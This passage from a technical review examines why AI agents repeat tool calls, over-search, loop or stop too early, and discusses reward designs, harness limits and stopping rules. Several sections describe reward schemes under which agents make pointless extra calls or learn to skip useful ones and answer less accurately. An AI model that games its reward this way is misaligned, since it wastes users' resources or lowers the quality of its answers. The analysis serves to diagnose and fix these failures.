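The best-known example from a large model is an agent playing Pokémon. According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, though the report calls this anecdotal. A long context contains more actions to copy but also makes the game harder to keep track of, so the observation fits both explanations. The preference for recently found tools on PlanBench-XL also fits both.

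Copying could also explain the loops in the Wikipedia game. When Gemini 3 went back and forth between two pages, the list of visited pages in its prompt contained the kind of pattern that induction heads continue. But Ziomek and colleagues didn't test the model without the list.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the earlier answers in the model's history with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The score depended only on whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited error didn't count against the model.

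Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after 100 correct turns, so the length of the history wasn't the problem. They still did worse after a history of mistakes. This result supports the first premise, since the models continued the pattern in their context. It doesn't show that they repeat actions, because each turn required a new sum.

The same study did not find this effect in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The harness also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the context, which may have made each turn more independent.

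The researchers also read annotated failures from agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating their mistakes. They judged that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this effect. In one of their examples, an agent's notes didn't account for which objects it had visited, which seems at least as much like losing track of its progress.

### Why reasoning models loop

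Reasoning training doesn't remove all repetition. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token passage appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. More random decoding largely removed the loops, but smaller models still wrote longer responses than larger ones.

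OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the model whose reasoning it learned from, looped in only 4%. A general tendency to copy doesn't explain this difference. Pipis and colleagues think the smaller model learned imperfectly. Suppose the training examples make progress 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn. If the model can't tell which of five ways forward is correct, it spreads the 70% over all five and gives each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single choice, so a model with greedy decoding makes it every time. An agent that doesn't know what else to try might repeat a search for the same reason.

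They also trained a small model to find its way through a simple network. Its preferences at a junction tended to stay the same from one visit to the next, which could have come from copying its previous choice. But its second-ranked choice also stayed the same 60% of the time, and the model couldn't have copied that from its earlier actions because greedy decoding never selected it.

Copying may still keep a loop going once something else has started it. In the same network, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant during a loop. When the researchers made one in a thousand training examples an endless loop, that probability climbed towards 100% as the model repeated itself. Self-reinforcement may therefore depend on a small amount of repetitive training data.

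### Sticking with a search and rewording it

Past actions can also influence an agent that doesn't repeat them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, collected 245 sets of clearly irrelevant search results, for which the agent should have searched again with a different query. They presented the results either as the outcome of the model's own search or as information from elsewhere. Almost all the models were about 15–30% better at rejecting the results when the search wasn't their own.

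Zhang and colleagues call this inertia bias, but the models weren't literally copying the earlier action. The last action in the context was a search, so copying the type of action would have led to another search, which was correct. Instead, the models opened one of the irrelevant pages. They may have been sticking to their query, or they may have learned in training that opening a page usually follows a search. The researchers didn't investigate the mechanism.

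Reworded searches are a more direct problem for the copying explanation. Liu and Zhu's search agents rarely sent nearly the same query twice in a row, and an induction head that copies tokens can't explain a query in new words. However, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports other heads that copy whole words and their meaning. When the heads that copy individual tokens were disabled, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. An agent could therefore copy the idea of a search and change its wording. But an agent that still needs the answer should also try new wording, so reworded searches are weak evidence for either explanation.

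### Keeping the result and removing the call

To separate copying from losing track, an experiment has to remove the earlier call from the context while keeping what the agent learned from it. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *DeLoop*, using Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tool-use tasks. They took 150 points at which the agent had repeated a call and received an identical result, and sampled its next action from several versions of the context. With the original call and result in place, the agent repeated the call 15.3% of the time. When the context gave the returned value without saying that the agent had made the call, the rate was 18.9%. With no record of the call or its result, the rate was 43.3%.

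If agents repeated calls because they were copying earlier actions, removing the call should have reduced repetition, but it didn't. Repetition depended on whether the agent had the information. Chen and colleagues used another 150 such points in a second experiment, in which they also varied whether the call had been carried out.

| What the context contained | Agent made the call next |
|---|---|
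| History before the call | 73.7% |
| The same history, with a note proposing the call | 73.9% |
| The same history, with a note giving the call and its result | 29.0% |
| History ending just after the call | 4.9% |
| Full history up to the repeat | 16.5% |
| Full history without the record of the call | 53.3% |

Mentioning the call without running it made no difference, although it put the call into the context. The agent was also least likely to repeat a call it had just made. It repeated calls more often as the history grew, as one would expect if it was losing track. Some of that increase probably comes from the choice of test points, since the researchers picked moments at which the agent had gone on to repeat itself.

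Evidence from summarising the history supports the same conclusion. Summarising removes old calls from the context, but it raised the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained a loop from 29.0% to 57.3%. On the 139 tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro's history became long enough to need a summary, its rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate hardly changed, at 44.0% without summaries and 43.7% with them.

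Missing records don't explain all of the repetition. Even with summaries, 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs included an exact repeat of a call that was still in its context. Lists of past calls didn't reliably reduce looping. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped in 64.4% of runs when its summaries included a structured list of actions, compared with 47.1% with ordinary summaries. Copying could account for this, since the list puts the old calls back into the context. But of two similar lists tested with Qwen3-8B, one raised the loop rate and the other lowered it.

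These experiments leave largely untested whether copying reinforces itself in larger agents, because they mostly concern an agent's first repeat and copying should matter most after several. A better test would state the result once and vary only how many times the call appears before it. If an agent that can still see the answer repeats the call more often after eight copies than after one, losing track of the answer can't explain the increase.

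## Training rewards and unclear tools as explanations

An agent can know which subgoals are satisfied and still make calls that look wasteful. Its training may have given it no reason to limit its calls, or a tool's reply may have left it unsure whether there was more to find. Neither explanation requires the agent to have lost track of its history or copied an earlier call. If either is right, changing the reward or the tool should reduce the extra calls even if the agent gets no better at tracking its progress.

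### When an extra call costs nothing

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A more general version of the expected reward is

R = S − λN,

where S is the probability of success, N is the number of calls and λ is the price of a call. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.80 after ten calls, and ten more calls would raise this to 0.81.

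| Price per call | Reward for stopping at 10 calls | Reward for continuing to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The ten extra calls are worth making only if the penalty is below 0.001. With no penalty, continuing is the better choice even for an agent that knows exactly how far it has got. A high number of calls alone is therefore not evidence that an agent has a poor sense of its progress.

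The lack of a penalty for tool calls can explain speculative searches and double-checking better than exact repetition. Searching again for an address that is still in the context leaves S unchanged, so without a penalty the agent earns the same reward whether or not it searches. The reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages the habit. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) reports that agents built on different models can reach the same accuracy with different tool efficiency, and a reward for correct answers alone would score such agents equally.

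Some training methods reward extra tool calls. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists ReZero, whose retry reward is 1 + γ + γ² + …, with one term for each retry, provided the output has a valid format. Each retry adds to the reward even if it finds nothing, though if γ is 0.5, the second adds half as much as the first. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward for using tools made a model call its image tools more often, and some of the added calls were noisy or redundant.

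### What answer-only training does to searching

The most direct evidence for the reward argument comes from *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tracked a search agent trained with a reward for correct answers only. By step 50, the agent searched on almost every question, including those it could have answered from memory. The share of its searches made after it already had sufficient evidence kept rising and approached 50%. The agent may have learned a crude rule that searching helps, but not when to stop.

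Answer-only training doesn't always increase the number of searches. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *To Search or Not to Search*, compared two Qwen2.5 models before and after such training. To find unnecessary searches, they returned to each point where the agent had searched and made it answer instead. If the answer was correct, they counted the search as over-searching. They counted any wrong final answer as under-searching, even though another search might not have helped. The table gives results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and includes a later correction step the researchers designed.

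| Model | Stage | Correct answers | Searches per question | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Before training | 17.4% | 1.14 | 12.7% | 76.5% |
| 7B | Answer-only training | 38.1% | 2.01 | 32.8% | 52.1% |
| 7B | With correction | 39.4% | 1.90 | 30.8% | 51.8% |
| 14B | Before training | 26.0% | 1.71 | 19.3% | 65.9% |
| 14B | Answer-only training | 44.0% | 1.02 | 32.3% | 50.2% |
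| 14B | With correction | 45.4% | 0.96 | 30.4% | 49.7% |

After answer-only training, the smaller model searched more and the larger one searched less, yet the over-search rate rose for both. Part of that rise may be a side effect of improvement. A model that has become better at answering could have answered earlier on more questions, so more of its searches count as unnecessary. (The paper's text also gives a smaller rise for the 7B model, from 19.6% to 26.3%.)

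Agents that reason about images show how much the effect depends on the task. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), the average number of tool calls fell during reinforcement learning from about 0.63 per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12, although there was no explicit penalty for unnecessary calls. The paper attributes the drop to the agent learning to be selective. The tools may also have seldom changed the answer, giving the agent little reason to keep using them. In the visual reasoning study that tried a reward for tool use, the model had often skipped its tools and guessed when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Rewarding only the answer seems to increase tool calls when they clearly improve accuracy, as searching does for a small model with limited knowledge.

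### Putting a price on calls

Tang and colleagues found that a fixed penalty for each search, the obvious remedy, lowered accuracy. Training collapsed at around step 250, and the number of searches fell sharply. Early in training, an agent may search so badly that a search raises its chance of success by only 0.02. If the penalty is 0.05 per search, the agent learns to avoid searching before it has learned to search well.

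A fixed rule about which questions need a search also becomes outdated. In the same experiments, the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Tang and colleagues therefore made the penalty depend on what the agent could currently do. During training, the agent attempts each question several times with the search tool and several times without it. The penalty then depends on the results:

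- If at least two attempts without searching succeed, every search costs α.
- If only attempts with searching succeed, the agent pays α for each search beyond the smallest number used in any successful attempt.
- If the attempts don't settle the matter, searching is free.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so an agent gains nothing by giving a quick wrong one to avoid it. It starts only after accuracy has stopped improving under the ordinary reward. When Tang and colleagues introduced it for a 3-billion-parameter model, searches fell from about 2.0 per question to below 1.0, while answer quality dipped slightly and then held steady. Without the delay, final accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%.

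The next table compares the 7-billion-parameter version with two other trained agents, Search-R1 and HiPRAG, using results averaged over seven sets of questions. Search-R1's stopping didn't depend on how long a broken source had been failing. It learned from a reward for correct answers, while HiPRAG also received rewards for individual search steps.

| Measure | Search-R1 | HiPRAG | SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
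| Accuracy | 42.9% | 49.8% | 48.7% |
| Searches per question | 1.25 | 2.19 | 0.97 |
| Searches made after finding enough | 18.9% | 19.5% | 6.3% |
| Unnecessary searching on questions answerable from memory | 82.8% | 100.0% | 45.9% |

SAAS came within about one point of HiPRAG's accuracy with fewer than half the searches. The comparison with Search-R1 doesn't isolate the effect of the search penalty, because the two methods also reward answers differently. The drop in searches within a single training run is better evidence that the penalty reduced them.

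Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, tried a different kind of price. They scale the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with the number of tool calls, m. In one version the factor is

cos(mπ / (2m + c)),

where c controls how quickly it shrinks. With c = 4, a correct answer earns 1 if the agent made no calls, 0.87 after one call, 0.71 after two and 0.5 after four. A second version compares each run with the shortest successful run for the same question, so a question that needs four calls doesn't count against the agent in the way an easy one would.

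This training cut tool calls by up to 68.3% while keeping accuracy comparable. Wang and colleagues also report that "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls, rose by up to 215.4%. The second figure adds little to the first, because cutting calls by 68.3% at the same accuracy raises productivity by about 215%.

### Better judgment or general reluctance

An agent that makes fewer tool calls may have become better at recognising when it has enough information, or it may just have become less willing to call tools. The cosine reward can encourage this reluctance. Suppose an agent would be right 60% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after four calls. With c = 4, the average reward is 0.60 for answering from memory and 0.45 for making the calls, so training favours the less accurate choice. Productivity also favours answering from memory, so it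 can't be used to detect the problem.

Better judgment should remove redundant calls and leave most useful ones in place, and the averages in the SAAS comparison roughly fit this. Searches made after the agent had found enough information fell by roughly three-quarters, from about 0.24 per question with Search-R1 to about 0.06 with SAAS. All other searches fell by only about a tenth, from 1.01 to 0.91. SAAS also adjusted its number of searches more to the questions. It averaged 0.56 on TriviaQA and 1.30 on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, while Search-R1 averaged 1.11 and 1.38.

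So SAAS had learned something more specific than searching less. But it may have learned to recognise which questions look easy before it starts, rather than to track its progress. An agent can search once on one kind of question and twice on another without checking what the searches found. Tang and colleagues didn't rule this out, because they didn't compare decisions at the same step after different results, as the experiments with a broken search tool did.

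Reluctance is easier to see in the correction step of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They paired alternative runs from the same point. In the preferred run, the agent answered at once if it had originally searched unnecessarily, and searched again if it had originally answered wrongly. They then trained the agent to favour the preferred run in each pair, without penalising tool calls.

With both kinds of pair, the 7B model searched about 6% less and made slightly fewer errors of both kinds. Training without the pairs that encouraged more searching reduced searches further, to 1.76 per question, and lowered over-searching to 28.8%, but under-searching rose to 53.6%, above its level before the correction. Training with only the pairs that encouraged searching had the opposite effect, with over-searching at 35.8% and under-searching at 44.1%. Training only against unnecessary calls therefore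 made the agent stop more readily in general, including when it should have continued.

The balanced version reduced under-searching by only 0.3 points, and Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, so this is weak evidence of better judgment. They also asked agents whether they already knew the answer. The agents said yes in 57.5% of cases where a search was unnecessary and in 48.6% of cases where it was useful. An agent this poor at judging what it knows can't respond precisely to a penalty on searching, however well its training sets that penalty.

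### Agents that can see the price

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on travel-planning tasks in which each tool's description states its price. Each task consists of steps such as identifying a preference, searching for candidates and filtering them. The agent can use a separate tool for each step or a combined tool that does several. Single-step tools cost between 15 and 25 units, and a combined tool costs as much as the tools it replaces, plus or minus a small random amount. The agent has to finish the task at the lowest total cost.

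On five-step tasks, GPT-5 chose the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of the runs that reached the goal, compared with 83.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13.7% for GPT-4o. On eight-step tasks, GPT-5's rate fell to 74.8% and Gemini's to 35.2%. When prices changed during the task, GPT-5's rate in the hardest setting was 34.9%.

These rates make the waste look greater than it was. A five-step task costs about 100 units, and the random differences between routes are small. Excluding repeated and extra calls, GPT-4o paid only 0.23 units more than the minimum on average, even though it almost always missed the cheapest route. An agent has to list the possible combinations and compare nearly equal totals to find that route. Models that listed more routes did better, and models also improved when the researchers made the price differences larger. Most failures to match the cheapest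 route are therefore errors in planning and arithmetic rather than redundant calls.

Redundant calls were rare. Over 381 tasks, no model repeated successful calls more than 16 times in total, and GPT-5 did so 11 times in roughly 1,000 calls. Only two models made any calls after reaching the goal, Qwen3-14B with seven and Gemini 2.5 Pro with two. Calling a tool before obtaining the input it needed was a much more common error. GPT-4o did this 318 times and Llama-3.1-8B did it 347 times.

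Liu and colleagues attribute all of these errors to insufficient progress awareness. But an agent could call a tool too early either because it believes an earlier step is finished or because it misreads what the tool requires. The agents seldom made the opposite error of redoing finished work, perhaps partly because each tool in the benchmark has specified input and output types, so a successful result plainly shows which step is complete. The tasks are also short, averaging two to three and a half valid calls.

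### The query that ran 254 times

Tools in ordinary use can be much less clear. Armin Catovic's blog post *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (2026) describes an agent at the company Funnel that answers questions about company data. Funnel randomly assigned each new task to one of two models, GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM sent an identical database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another, and every call succeeded.

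In one of the two runs (the post doesn't specify which), the agent was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only the first 20 rows as a preview. The query had worked, but running it again couldn't return the remaining rows. The agent had not yet met its subgoal, so the repeated calls were redundant but did not count as overshoot.

An unclear result gives an agent a sensible reason to try again once or twice, since the first reply may have been incomplete or a second call might return the next 20 rows. That reason disappears once the same rows have come back several times, so the preview alone can't explain the hundredth repeat. The preview may have started the loop, and the agent may have continued it because it was copying its earlier calls, had lost track of its progress or had no other ideas.

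The reward argument doesn't explain much about this run either. A repeat that returns the same 20 rows can't raise the chance of success, and a few hundred repeats can lower it by filling the context.

The comparison between models shows that the tool wasn't the only cause. On average, GLM made 19 tool calls per task and Opus made 11. Each model call took GLM 7.8 seconds and Opus 18.1, but GLM took 14% longer to finish a task. Some saved instructions also referred to database tables and fields that didn't exist, and some tools had ambiguous descriptions. According to armincat, Opus overcame most of these problems. Tasks were assigned at random, so GLM is unlikely to have received harder ones, although the post doesn't give the number of tasks.

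That number matters because a few extreme runs can distort an average. The two long loops contained at least 367 calls. If GLM handled 100 tasks, those two runs alone added almost four calls to its average, about half the difference between the models. The typical difference could then be much smaller than eight calls. The post also doesn't report how often each model completed its tasks, so the lower call count doesn't show that Opus gave equally good answers.

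The tool is still simple to fix. A reply such as "rows 1–20 of 3,000; repeating this query returns the same rows" would make clear both that data is missing and that an identical call won't supply it. Catovic recommends separating previews from complete results and giving agents a clear way to request the next batch. Funnel later got GLM working well, but the post gives no figures for the change, and the company has since moved to GLM-5.3. A proper test would run the same model on the same tasks with the old and new replies.

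Agents handle error messages better than failures that look like successes, such as the silent tool failures in PlanBench-XL. Models differ in how well they detect these failures, so a tool that one model uses without trouble may cause the model that replaces it to loop.

### Loops that the code doesn't limit

The query could run 254 times because nothing in the harness stopped it sooner. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for harnesses with no effective stopping limit. Their program reads an agent's source code, traces the paths by which the agent could keep calling a model or a tool, and checks whether a limit, such as a maximum number of turns, covers each whole path. A limit on an inner loop isn't enough if an outer loop can restart that loop indefinitely.

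The program flagged 74 possible cases in 6,549 public code repositories for agents. Manual review confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those searched. The most common types were retries without a limit (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14). In 26 of the 68 cases, one of the causes the reviewers listed was an exit that depended on the model's output.

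In some of these loops, the harness itself repeats the work. The LiteRAG project asks a model to write a plan. If the plan has the wrong format, the code discards the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts. When a model returns an empty reply, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. Because the code triggers these extra calls, improving the model's awareness of its progress wouldn't prevent them.

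The true share of projects with such loops is probably higher than 0.7%. When Hou and colleagues used two other AI-based methods to search the 264 projects in which their program had initially found suspicious loops, they found seven more cases. They didn't run this check on the other 6,285 projects. Their program also handles only Python code written with eight frameworks. But an unbounded loop in the code doesn't mean that the agent often gets stuck in it, because the model may nearly always produce the output that ends the loop.

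Even with a firm limit, an agent can make redundant calls. Hou and colleagues excluded cases in which an agent merely makes no progress, because they can't be identified from the source code. A harness with a limit of 300 calls would pass their test and still let an agent run the same query 254 times.

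## How to decide when to stop, and what stopping early costs

An agent should stop when the expected gain from another call is smaller than the cost of making it. Once the agent can tell that a subgoal is satisfied, further calls on it gain nothing. The decision is harder when the agent can't be sure that it has finished, or that it can finish at all.

### What the next call is worth

Suppose an agent is querying a source that may be dead. The source is dead with probability 0.5 and then never helps. If it works, each query has a 0.5 chance of returning the answer. A working source gives k useless results in a row with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so after k useless results the chance that it works is

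(0.5 × 2⁻ᵏ) / (0.5 × 2⁻ᵏ + 0.5) = 1/(1 + 2ᵏ).

Suppose also that finding the answer scores 0.5 more than guessing from memory, and that each query lowers the score by 0.04. Before subtracting that 0.04, the expected gain from the next query is 0.5 × 0.5/(1 + 2ᵏ).

| Useless results so far | Chance that the source works | Expected gain from the next query | Worth 0.04? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 | Yes |
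| 1 | 33% | 0.083 | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | 0.050 | Yes |
| 3 | 11% | 0.028 | No |

The agent should make a third query but not a fourth. Looking one query ahead is enough here because each useless result also lowers the value of all later queries. If the source were only temporarily down, the agent would have to plan further ahead, because it might have to get through two failures before a third query works.

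An agent limited to three queries gets an average net reward of 0.124, compared with 0.085 for a limit of one and 0.049 for a limit of eight. Even under the best rule, one in nine of the sources the agent abandons still works, so a few premature stops don't prove that a rule is bad.

An agent should make more queries when the answer is worth more, but not many more. If the answer were worth 5 instead of 0.5, the agent should make at most six queries, which is only twice as many for ten times the gain.

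Real agents don't have these probabilities, so a fixed threshold relies on a guess about them. Such a rule can still help an agent that is bad at deciding when to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, every model succeeded more often when the harness enforced the stopping rule than when the model was only told the rule.

The same arithmetic applies to checks on finished work. Suppose an address update has a 10% chance of having failed, a false report to the customer carries a penalty of 1, and a check carries a penalty of 0.04. A check that catches the failure is worth 0.10, so the agent should make it. If the database has already confirmed the update and the chance of failure is only 1%, the check is worth just 0.01 and the agent should skip it.

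### Missed completion and false completion

A missed completion occurs when an agent doesn't recognise that it has satisfied a subgoal and keeps working on it. The opposite mistake, treating an unfinished subgoal as done, is a false completion. Making an agent or a checker more cautious about accepting work as finished tends to reduce false completions but increase missed ones.

*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robots move objects around a tabletop, measured both errors. The researchers showed ten models annotated camera images and asked whether a given subgoal, such as putting a carrot on a plate, was complete. The table shows results for five of the models.

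| Model | Finished subgoals missed | Unfinished subgoals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 46.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 40.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23.8% | 15.2% |

Among these models, the ones that missed fewer finished subgoals accepted more unfinished ones. But a weak model can do badly on both. Qwen3-VL-2B missed 31.8% of finished subgoals and accepted 65.9% of unfinished ones.

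The better balance depends on how often the harness checks each subgoal. If it checks an unfinished subgoal ten times and the errors are independent, Gemini 3.7 Flash has a 29% chance of wrongly accepting it at least once, and GPT-6 Astra has a 77% chance. Errors on similar images are probably related, so the real figures would be lower, but a checker that runs after every step still needs a very low rate of false acceptance.

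*LADDER* also introduces a robot agent, PSP-Agent, that makes a list of goals, works through it, and then plans again from a new image. If the new plan is empty, the agent treats the task as finished. On one task with two goals, the agent spent 57% of its steps standing still after producing an empty plan, while a third of the goals were still unmet. These figures come from a warning in the agent's prompt, not from the benchmark's results, so they are best treated as an anecdote. Across the benchmark, PSP-Agent wrongly marked 16.2% of its subgoals as complete.

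The harness now responds to a first empty plan by sending that warning and prompting the agent to look again. It ends the run only after a second empty plan. But pushing the agent to do more can undo finished work. The prompts discourage repeating a goal that has succeeded, because the arm may knock the object over or take it back out of its container.

Other robot systems in *LADDER* moved on without checking that a subgoal was complete, and left 32.6–43.4% of subgoals unfinished for that reason. Making the harness stricter by adding a model that checked the camera image reduced this to 3.4%, but success on whole tasks rose only from 21.7% to 25.0%. The robot often lacked the skill to complete an early subgoal, so it now kept retrying it and never reached the later ones.

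### When only outside help can finish the task

An agent may also need to stop because it can't make further progress. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents solvable bugs and then broke something in the environment, for example by making the source code read-only. A program marked the step where the agent had seen enough to know it needed outside help. By then, trying again had almost no expected benefit.

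Agents facing such a lasting obstacle reached this point after 7.5 steps on average, but then made another 38.9 calls. In 34.0% of runs they used all 80 steps. They could have stopped at any time by submitting their work and marking it as unverified.

The researchers then added a tool for handing the task to a human and instructions on when to use it. The average number of calls after the marked step fell to 17.5, and the share of runs that used up their steps fell to 6.7%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

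The new option also caused some false stops. In tasks with temporary faults, the isolated environment where the agent ran its code recovered after two failed calls. In ten of these runs, the agent handed over without having changed any code, and all ten failed. Nine were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. But there were about 1,600 runs with temporary faults, so this loss was small compared with the number of pointless calls the option removed.

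Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues set the harness to detect telling combinations of errors and remind the model to review what it could still do. On tasks with lasting obstacles, requests for help that the harness accepted rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks with no fault hardly changed. The repairs depended on the harness fixing the environment after each accepted request, so an agent whose requests go unanswered would gain much less.

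Handing over is one form of what *AgentAbstain* (2026) calls agent abstention, which also includes refusing, asking for clarification and withholding a critical action that isn't justified. Its metrics score decisions to act and to abstain together, which guards against rewarding an agent that always abstains. The paper also notes that many agent actions are irreversible, so recognising the problem too late may not help.

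### Giving agents permission to quit

A simpler method is to let an agent quit whenever it seems stuck or finished. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four open models, all now old. In one version, the prompt gave the agent the option to exit. In another, after every step, the same model answered a separate yes-or-no question about whether to end the run. In a third, the agent had to confirm the exit after this separate check suggested it.

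The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, the simulated household, with average steps in brackets. The limit was 40 steps.

| Model | No early exit | Exit instruction | Separate check | Check, then confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% (33.4) | 14.2% (15.9) | 20.9% (9.6) | 21.6% (16.8) |
| Mistral 7B | 20.9% (34.8) | 14.9% (23.9) | 11.2% (24.9) | 17.2% (32.7) |
| Mistral 24B | 58.2% (25.9) | 31.3% (17.4) | 57.5% (20.5) | 57.5% (25.7) |
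| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1% (19.0) | 61.2% (13.8) | 70.2% (13.4) | 80.6% (17.0) |

Whether saving steps is worthwhile depends on the value of a completed task. With the separate check, Llama 3.1 70B saved 5.6 steps per task and lost 5.9 percentage points of success. That is worthwhile only if a completed task is worth less than about 95 steps (5.6/0.059). The break-even value is about 32 steps for Mistral 24B with the exit instruction. It is over 1,000 steps for Llama 3.1 8B with the separate check, although that estimate rests on a difference of about three tasks.

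The check could not lower Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on ALFWorld by much, because the model failed most of those tasks anyway. In BabyAI, a grid world, the same check cut its success rate from 41.1% to 16.1% and its average run from 27.1 steps to 6.6.

Lu and colleagues measured false stops through the progress they cost. Progress is the share of subgoals completed, and the loss on each task is

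max(progress without early exit − progress with it, 0).

This measure overstates the harm because it counts tasks on which the second run happened to go worse and ignores those on which it went better. Llama 3.1 70B had an average loss of 5.8 points with the check and confirmation, even though its overall progress rose from 81.1% to 84.0%. The measure of redundant steps counts those taken after the last new subgoal but assigns zero to every successful run, so it covers wasted effort in failed runs and leaves out any steps an agent takes after succeeding.

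Quitting early is more valuable when another model can use the remaining steps. When Lu and colleagues let Mistral 24B exit early and had Llama 3.1 70B take over within the same 40-step budget, success rose by more than ten percentage points over Mistral 24B alone. Llama alone succeeded on 76.1% of the tasks, so using it from the start would probably have worked better still, but using it only on the difficult tasks may be cheaper.

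### Telling agents to carry on

Agents that give up too soon can be prompted to continue. Liu and colleagues tried this on the version of PlanBench-XL in which the harness replaces some necessary tools but leaves at least one route to the answer. Whenever an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, the harness prompted it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points and remained far less accurate than they were with working tools.

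The test made it easier for agents to improve, because the harness had access to the correct answer and interrupted only wrong ones. An ordinary harness would sometimes interrupt a correct answer, and the agent might abandon it. The prompt also revealed that the agent's answer was wrong. Agents gained little even with this help, so stopping too soon was probably not their main problem.

Some agents were also unlikely to receive the prompt. Under these conditions, 85.1% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's failed runs ended in exhausted searches, so the agent seldom offered an answer for the harness to reject. An agent that doesn't recognise a misleading tool will also gain little from more chances to call it. The result might differ in the ordinary version of the benchmark, which includes all the necessary tools.

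### Checking whether the evidence is sufficient

Both kinds of prompt pressure the agent without telling it what is missing. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) instead bases the decision to stop on evidence. It divides a question into the facts needed to answer it. For example, finding out where a film's director was born requires learning who directed the film and where that person was born. After each search, a small trained model compares every new sentence with each required fact and labels it a match, a partial match or no match. The search stops when every fact has a match.

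Tests of HALT used three sets of questions. Each question came with a small pool of paragraphs that included the evidence. The main 3-billion-parameter agent used all eight permitted searches on 78–88% of the questions. When a model predicted the required facts from the question, HALT saved 17% of searches on 2WikiMultihopQA, 18% on HotpotQA and 2% on MuSiQue. On all three sets, statistical tests ruled out an accuracy loss of 2 points or more.

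With the correct list of facts, HALT saved 37%, 45% and 20%, so a large part of the difficulty is knowing which facts to look for. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.6% to 29.7%, and the test couldn't rule out a loss greater than 2 points. Even with all its searches, the agent answered at most 31% of the questions in any set correctly, so there were few correct answers to lose by stopping early.

Asking a model whether the evidence was sufficient overall was less reliable. On HotpotQA, this method saved 28% of searches, but the model often approved stopping too early, and the answers were slightly worse than with HALT. Checking each fact separately helps reveal when a necessary one is missing, which can be hard to notice when one strong piece of evidence makes the answer look complete.

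The same check can also detect when an agent has stopped too soon. A 7-billion-parameter agent ended its search on 51% of the HotpotQA questions before HALT had found a match for every fact. Making it continue on those questions until it reached full coverage or eight searches raised its accuracy on them from 16.2% to 32.3%. Always making it search eight times produced 31.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from more searching. The coverage check identified which runs to extend and when to end them.

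This is a far larger gain than the prompts produced on PlanBench-XL, perhaps because the missing evidence was always in a small pool that the agent could search. When Roh and Han had the smaller agent search all of Wikipedia, HALT found full coverage on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, down from 67.6%, and saved 4% of searches. They tested no agents with more than 7 billion parameters.

The saving also depends on whether the user wants to reduce time or tokens. On HotpotQA with predicted facts, HALT reduced the time per question by 14%, but its checks used more tokens than the avoided searches would have.

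### Requiring evidence before the run can end

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, goes further and makes the agent prove that it may stop. To finish, the agent must submit a certificate in which every claim has four parts:

(slot, value, evidence, transform).

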